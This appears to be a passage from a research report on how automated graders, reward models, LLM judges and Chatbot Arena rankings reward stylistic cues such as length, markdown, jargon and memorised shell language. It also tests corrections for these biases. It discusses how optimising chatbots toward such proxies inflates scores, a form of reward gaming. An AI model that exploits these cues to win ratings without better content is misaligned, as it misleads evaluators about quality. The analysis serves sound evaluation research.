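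Reward models can also learn from their labels to score a chatbot's style highly. The models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained tended to give higher scores to the same chatbots that the users preferred. A machine's apparent bias toward machine writing may therefore have started with people's preference for particular chatbots.

### How optimisation breaks a proxy

A proxy for quality can be useful until writers start aiming for it. Suppose a grader sees 100 richly worded essays, 70 of them good, and 100 plain essays, 30 of them good. If it judges by wording alone, passing every richly worded essay and failing every plain one, it is right about 70 essays in each group, or 140 of the 200.

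Now suppose all the plain writers adopt rich wording without improving their essays in any other way. The grader passes all 200 essays, but only 100 are good. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The outcome depends on who learns the trick:

| Who switches to rich wording | Right decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| Half the plain writers, good and bad alike | 120 of 200 | 60% |
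| All the plain writers | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Only the plain writers with bad essays | 70 of 200 | 35% |

In the last row, the grader does worse than chance. It passes the 70 bad essays that have switched from plain wording and fails 30 good ones for using it. Coaching could have this effect if it mainly reached weak writers.

The example assumes that rich wording adds nothing to an essay. If students become better writers as they learn new words, the grader loses less accuracy. A grader that combines many cues is also harder to mislead, because a student has to learn all of them. AI removes much of that protection, since it can supply good grammar, organisation and vocabulary together.

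### Coached essays from mainland China

The best-known sign of this in a real exam comes from an ETS study that Perelman quotes, in which e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did (d = 0.60). Here d is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.60 would move an essay from the middle of the human scores to about the 73rd percentile.

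Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) report in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* that e-rater's average scores were almost identical to human ones for most groups. ETS researchers suggested that e-rater might have been lenient with some groups because of memorised passages from coaching schools, which have the grammar and organisation it rewards.

Perelman suggests another possible cause, which is that e-rater misses many of the errors Mandarin speakers commonly make with articles such as "a" and "the". If this were the main reason, e-rater should also inflate scores for essays from Taiwan, where many people speak Mandarin too. Bridgeman and colleagues found no such inflation, so an explanation specific to the mainland, such as its coaching schools, is more likely.

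The TOEFL complicates this argument. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL scores for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Memorised paragraphs could be the cause there too, if TOEFL coaching was more widespread than GRE coaching. But errors that e-rater misses could also matter more on the TOEFL, because its candidates are still proving their English and may make more of them, so the pattern across countries doesn't settle the question.

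Human raters' comments give some support to the coaching explanation. In an ETS report quoted by TOEFL Resources, raters said they were trained to treat shell language neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater had no such training, and the report acknowledges that e-rater "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of shell language. The raters also thought some students used prepared phrases cleverly to organise their own ideas.

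The gap doesn't measure the effect of coaching, because nobody compared coached students with similar uncoached ones, and students from different countries differ in many ways. Ramineni and Williamson also didn't settle whether the fault was with e-rater, the human raters or both. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning some students to learn shell language, then comparing how much their scores rise with e-rater and with human raters.

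### Do the cues grow when chatbots train on preferences?

Preference training can act on a chatbot much as coaching acts on a student. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) gives the usual account. People who rate responses tend to prefer clearly structured prose, so training on their ratings makes chatbots use more headers, lists and bold type than the base models they started from. (A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet had training to act as an assistant.)

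Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for similar growth in vocabulary. They gave the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, a base model and a chatbot, and asked each version to continue the text. The table shows the frequency of some words per million.

| Word | Base model | Chatbot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
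| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 times |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 times |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 times |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 times |

The largest increase, for "nuanced", is the least certain because the base model used the word only once or twice in the whole sample. But the trend is hard to dismiss, since the chatbot used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the second halves of the same abstracts. The increase in "firstly" and "secondly" suggests that training can make a model use more connectives, but it doesn't show that a grader rewards them.

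Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They had Llama write many versions of 50 abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the favoured words. They recruited readers mostly from African countries, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. The readers preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the preference seems real but very slight.

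A slight preference can grow in training, but perhaps not by this much. Llama's developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. In theory, it changes the relative probability of two responses as follows:

new ratio = old ratio × exp(reward gap / β)

β controls how close the chatbot must stay to its starting point. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. With β at 0.1, a common setting, one round of training multiplies the odds of the version with more favoured words over the other by exp(0.96), or 2.6. Five rounds with the same preference would multiply them by about 120, so repeated training could produce very large increases, although a single round at this setting could not.

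Other stages of training may also have contributed. For instance, the chatbot had learned to follow instructions partly from example responses, which may have contained the same words. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but their comparison of the two models can't isolate its effect.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of preferences by comparing two chatbots, one trained on preferences from GPT-4o and the other on a simple rule that favoured responses from larger models. The first wrote responses about 200 characters longer on average. The researchers suggest this was because GPT-4o prefers longer responses. The source of the preferences can therefore affect length, but the rule based on model size may have had its own effect on length.

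*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes the usual account. It compares how often 24 features appear in text from 13 models and in a large sample of human writing. On average, the models used "in conclusion" about 50 times as often as people did, and numbered lists about 19 times as often. The paper also compares four base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The figures below are each model's average across the features, where 1 would match the human rate.

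| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | .26 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | .26 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | .89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | .46 |

The evidence is too weak to support Mahapatra's conclusion that preference training doesn't make the style more extreme. None of the changes is statistically significant, but the average more than doubled in three of the four models, and a few features with enormous increases make the averages so variable that even a large change can fail the test. Mahapatra also identifies only the two Llama models as having had preference training, and the average rose in one and fell in the other. Juzek and Ward compared the same pair of Llama 3.2-3B models, and both studies found increases.

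Mahapatra's finding about base models is more persuasive. Their averages were already well above the human rate, so preference training can't be the only source of this style. He points out that people mostly ask language models for explanations, which contain more headers and lists than a mixture of novels, web pages and other documents. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from comparing different kinds of writing. He also suggests that formatting leads to more formatting, because a text with one header is likely to get another.

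Training doesn't always increase these cues. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared how several training methods changed a chatbot's style. DARLING made responses longer and doubled the use of lists, while DGRPO made them shorter and removed nearly all formatting. Developers can therefore increase or reduce a cue by changing what the training rewards.

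## How can a score be separated from style?

The corrections tested so far weaken the effect of particular cues, but none fully separates a score from style. Testing companies can flag suspicious essays, developers can change a reward model's training data, the people who run a ranking can adjust its formula, and users of an LLM judge can change its instructions.

### Warning flags and human raters

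E-rater flags unusual essays, such as those that are off-topic or too repetitious, to warn that its score may be unreliable. Cahill and colleagues explain that in a high-stakes test, a flagged essay typically goes to a person. The GRE practice site also rejected one of BABEL's nonsense essays for being too long.

Flags work best against obvious tricks such as exact repetition. E-rater's older flags missed BABEL's essays, so ETS built a separate detector for them. Cahill and colleagues expect essays that mix a little nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify, though the nonsense may also raise their scores less.

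A stricter flag catches more of these essays, but also more essays by honest writers. Pearson's engine flags essays that are unlike the rest, and Pearson can make it stricter for an exam than for classroom practice. Flags don't remove the credit that a cue has earned, so a student who adds a memorised introduction to an otherwise normal essay keeps whatever it gained if the essay isn't flagged.

A human rater can catch tricks that nobody anticipated, because a reader doesn't need to know how the writer produced an essay to see that it makes no sense. The GRE drops e-rater's score when it is far from the human rater's, but otherwise averages the two, so half of any smaller e-rater error remains in the final score.

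Human raters can't correct a bias that they share with the engine. If both give too much credit for length, their scores will agree and comparing them won't reveal the error.

Testing companies also need to try these tricks on their own engines. Cahill and colleagues cite a study that tested three short-answer engines by making answers longer, adding words from the question, or adding general academic words. The engines differed greatly in how easy they were to mislead, and the researchers concluded that this can't be judged from an engine's design alone.

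### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by adding examples to their training data. They started with pairs in which neither response had much of a cue. GPT-4o then added the cue to the worse response, and the researchers paired this version with the original better response, which kept its label as the better one. For example, GPT-4o would add jargon to a muddled explanation of blood pressure that had been labeled worse than a clear one.

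The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each cue and retrained the reward models on them, adding some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon cues. Average miscalibration across the five cues fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the changes for each cue in percentage points.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
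|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell only because it fell for vagueness and jargon. For the other three cues, it rose by an average of 1.7 points, which could be noise.

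Even the improvement for jargon is less impressive than it looks. The models' skew fell from 47.5% to 21.7%, almost the same as the human figure of 20.9%. But if the models' choices were unrelated to people's, those two rates would produce disagreement on

0.217 × 0.791 + 0.783 × 0.209 = 0.335

or about a third of pairs. Miscalibration started above 50% and fell by 17 points, so it was still at least about a third. The models learned to choose jargon as rarely as people do, but apparently not to recognise when people want it. The added pairs couldn't teach them this, because the version with added jargon was always the worse one.

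GPT-4o also added the cues to both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions. The models may therefore have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's rewrites. Jargon written by people would be a better test.

One model can learn several corrections at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained models on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for humans, and skew for vagueness fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Scores on RewardBench, the collection of better and worse responses, fell by only about 0.9% on average, and they barely changed when the researchers corrected one cue at a time. The researchers call RewardBench a coarse measure of usefulness, and they didn't train a chatbot with the corrected models.

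The experiment shows that new labels can change a model's preferences, but not that the original labels caused them, because new labels could also change preferences that had another cause.

Some of the remaining miscalibration of 32.5% is noise in the human votes, especially for length, and some may still come from the original labels. Another reward model supplied most of those labels, and a few hundred new pairs may not fully offset them. The language model on which each reward model was built may also have had its own biases. A more direct test of the labels' effect would be to train reward models from the start on data in which each cue is equally common among better and worse responses.

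### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots from visitors' votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind the site, adds four style differences to that formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two chatbots. The four z terms measure how much the responses differ in length, lists, headers and bold type, and the g terms are coefficients that show how much each difference affects the votes. A regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. Each z is a normalised version of

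(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Twenty extra words hardly matter between responses of 500 and 520 words, where the fraction is 0.02, but they matter between responses of 20 and 40 words, where it is 0.33. (LMSYS counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) appears to contain the most recent published coefficients. It adds emojis and tone to the formula, so the two columns below aren't strictly comparable.

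| Cue | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |

LMSYS doesn't define "normalised". Suppose it means dividing by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference between two responses. If chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against chatbot B, its advantage is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If A's responses are usually one unit longer, length accounts for 0.249 of this under the 2024 coefficients. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. If A also leads by one unit each on lists, headers and bold type, those features account for another 0.074 and the win rate falls to 52%, so most of A's original lead came from style.

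Real rankings changed too. In August 2024, style control moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high as when length was included. Much of the apparent advantage of lists therefore came from the length of the responses that contained them, which suggests that voters care less about markdown than it first appears.

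Arena, as the site is now called, has since added other corrections. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. In these comparisons, voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, which controls for length, markdown and loading time. These controls moved GPT-5 Chat from second to first and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

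### Changing the judge's instructions

To improve LLM judges, Soumik tried showing each pair of responses in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts differed, providing a rubric, and asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A combined method used all three. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a standard set of questions and chatbot responses.

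| Judge | No correction | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined method gave the largest gains, and those for Claude and Gemini Flash are too large to be due to chance. But some of Flash's gain may come from calling more ties. It called 17 of the 400 comparisons a tie without correction and 65 with the combined method, which is closer to the 97 that people called.

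Judging each pair in both orders produces more ties, which lowers accuracy when one response is clearly better. On LLMBar, which pairs a good response with a bad but superficially appealing one, using both orders lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict worked better there and raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

Closer agreement with people didn't always mean less bias towards style. On Soumik's scale, where +1 means always choosing markdown, reasoning before judging reduced Claude's preference from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. The combined method improved Claude's agreement with people most, but slightly raised its preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.73.

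Reasoning first also made some judges favour padding. On the same scale for length, GPT-4o rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06. A judge that lists each response's strengths may find more to list in the longer one. None of the methods consistently reduced the preference for length.

The rubric alone did little to improve judging. It asked the judge to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. Agreement on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and on LLMBar the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. The judge gave its verdict separately, so the verdict didn't have to follow from the scores. Scoring completeness and depth may also encourage a judge to reward length.

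A more detailed rubric doesn't necessarily help, as Corsi and colleagues found with the universities' full marking rubrics. A rubric may work better if it lists specific points and a fixed formula adds up the credit, roughly as in the hybrid scorer Walsh and Ivan tested. Such a rubric can still favour long responses if most of its criteria give credit for including something, but criteria that penalise repetition or irrelevant material might counter this.

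Soumik advises giving both responses the same formatting before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but did not test either method in the study.

### Do these corrections remove deserved credit?

Corrections for style can go too far, because a cue sometimes helps the reader. A judge given every recipe as plain text can't reward the one with the better layout. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to penalise lists and flattery, the models' disagreement with people rose slightly for both cues. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the models hadn't favoured either cue more than people did before the training. The increases are small enough to be chance, but they are consistent with overcorrection.

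Tone can be part of what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues found that very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. They suggest this is because of requests such as "Roast me", which a polite response would not fulfil.

A correction can also remove credit for quality when quality causes the style. Suppose voters care only about how many useful points a response makes, and each point takes 100 words. Chatbot A usually makes four points and chatbot B makes three. Arena's formula includes length but not the number of points, so the regression attributes the effect of the extra point to length. Style control then removes A's lead. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a response that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning.

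Controlling for loading time raises the same difficulty. Scale AI found that voters favoured responses that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower and may give better answers, and Scale AI also found that extra reasoning helped on harder questions. Controlling for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and some of that drop may be a penalty for better answers.

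One reply is that the ordinary ranking estimates which chatbot people prefer, style included, while the corrected ranking estimates which they would prefer if both wrote in the same style. LMSYS published both so that readers could compare them. This reply holds as long as nobody treats the corrected ranking as a pure measure of quality. It also assumes that a chatbot could change its style without changing its content, which is more plausible for bold type than for length.

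Another option is to bring a model's preference for a cue to the human level instead of to zero. Developers could correct only the cues that a model favours more than people do, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they trained on length, jargon and vagueness together. They could also add pairs in which the cue improves a response, such as a recipe with numbered steps and the same recipe in one paragraph, so that the model learns when to reward it.

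The right amount of credit for style probably varies with the task. Arena found that style affected votes differently when chatbots answered from web searches, so in August 2025 it made the formula without the style correction the default for that ranking while it studied the difference. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and markdown. If the site randomly showed some voters the same response with and without headers, it could measure how much the headers themselves affected votes on different kinds of question.
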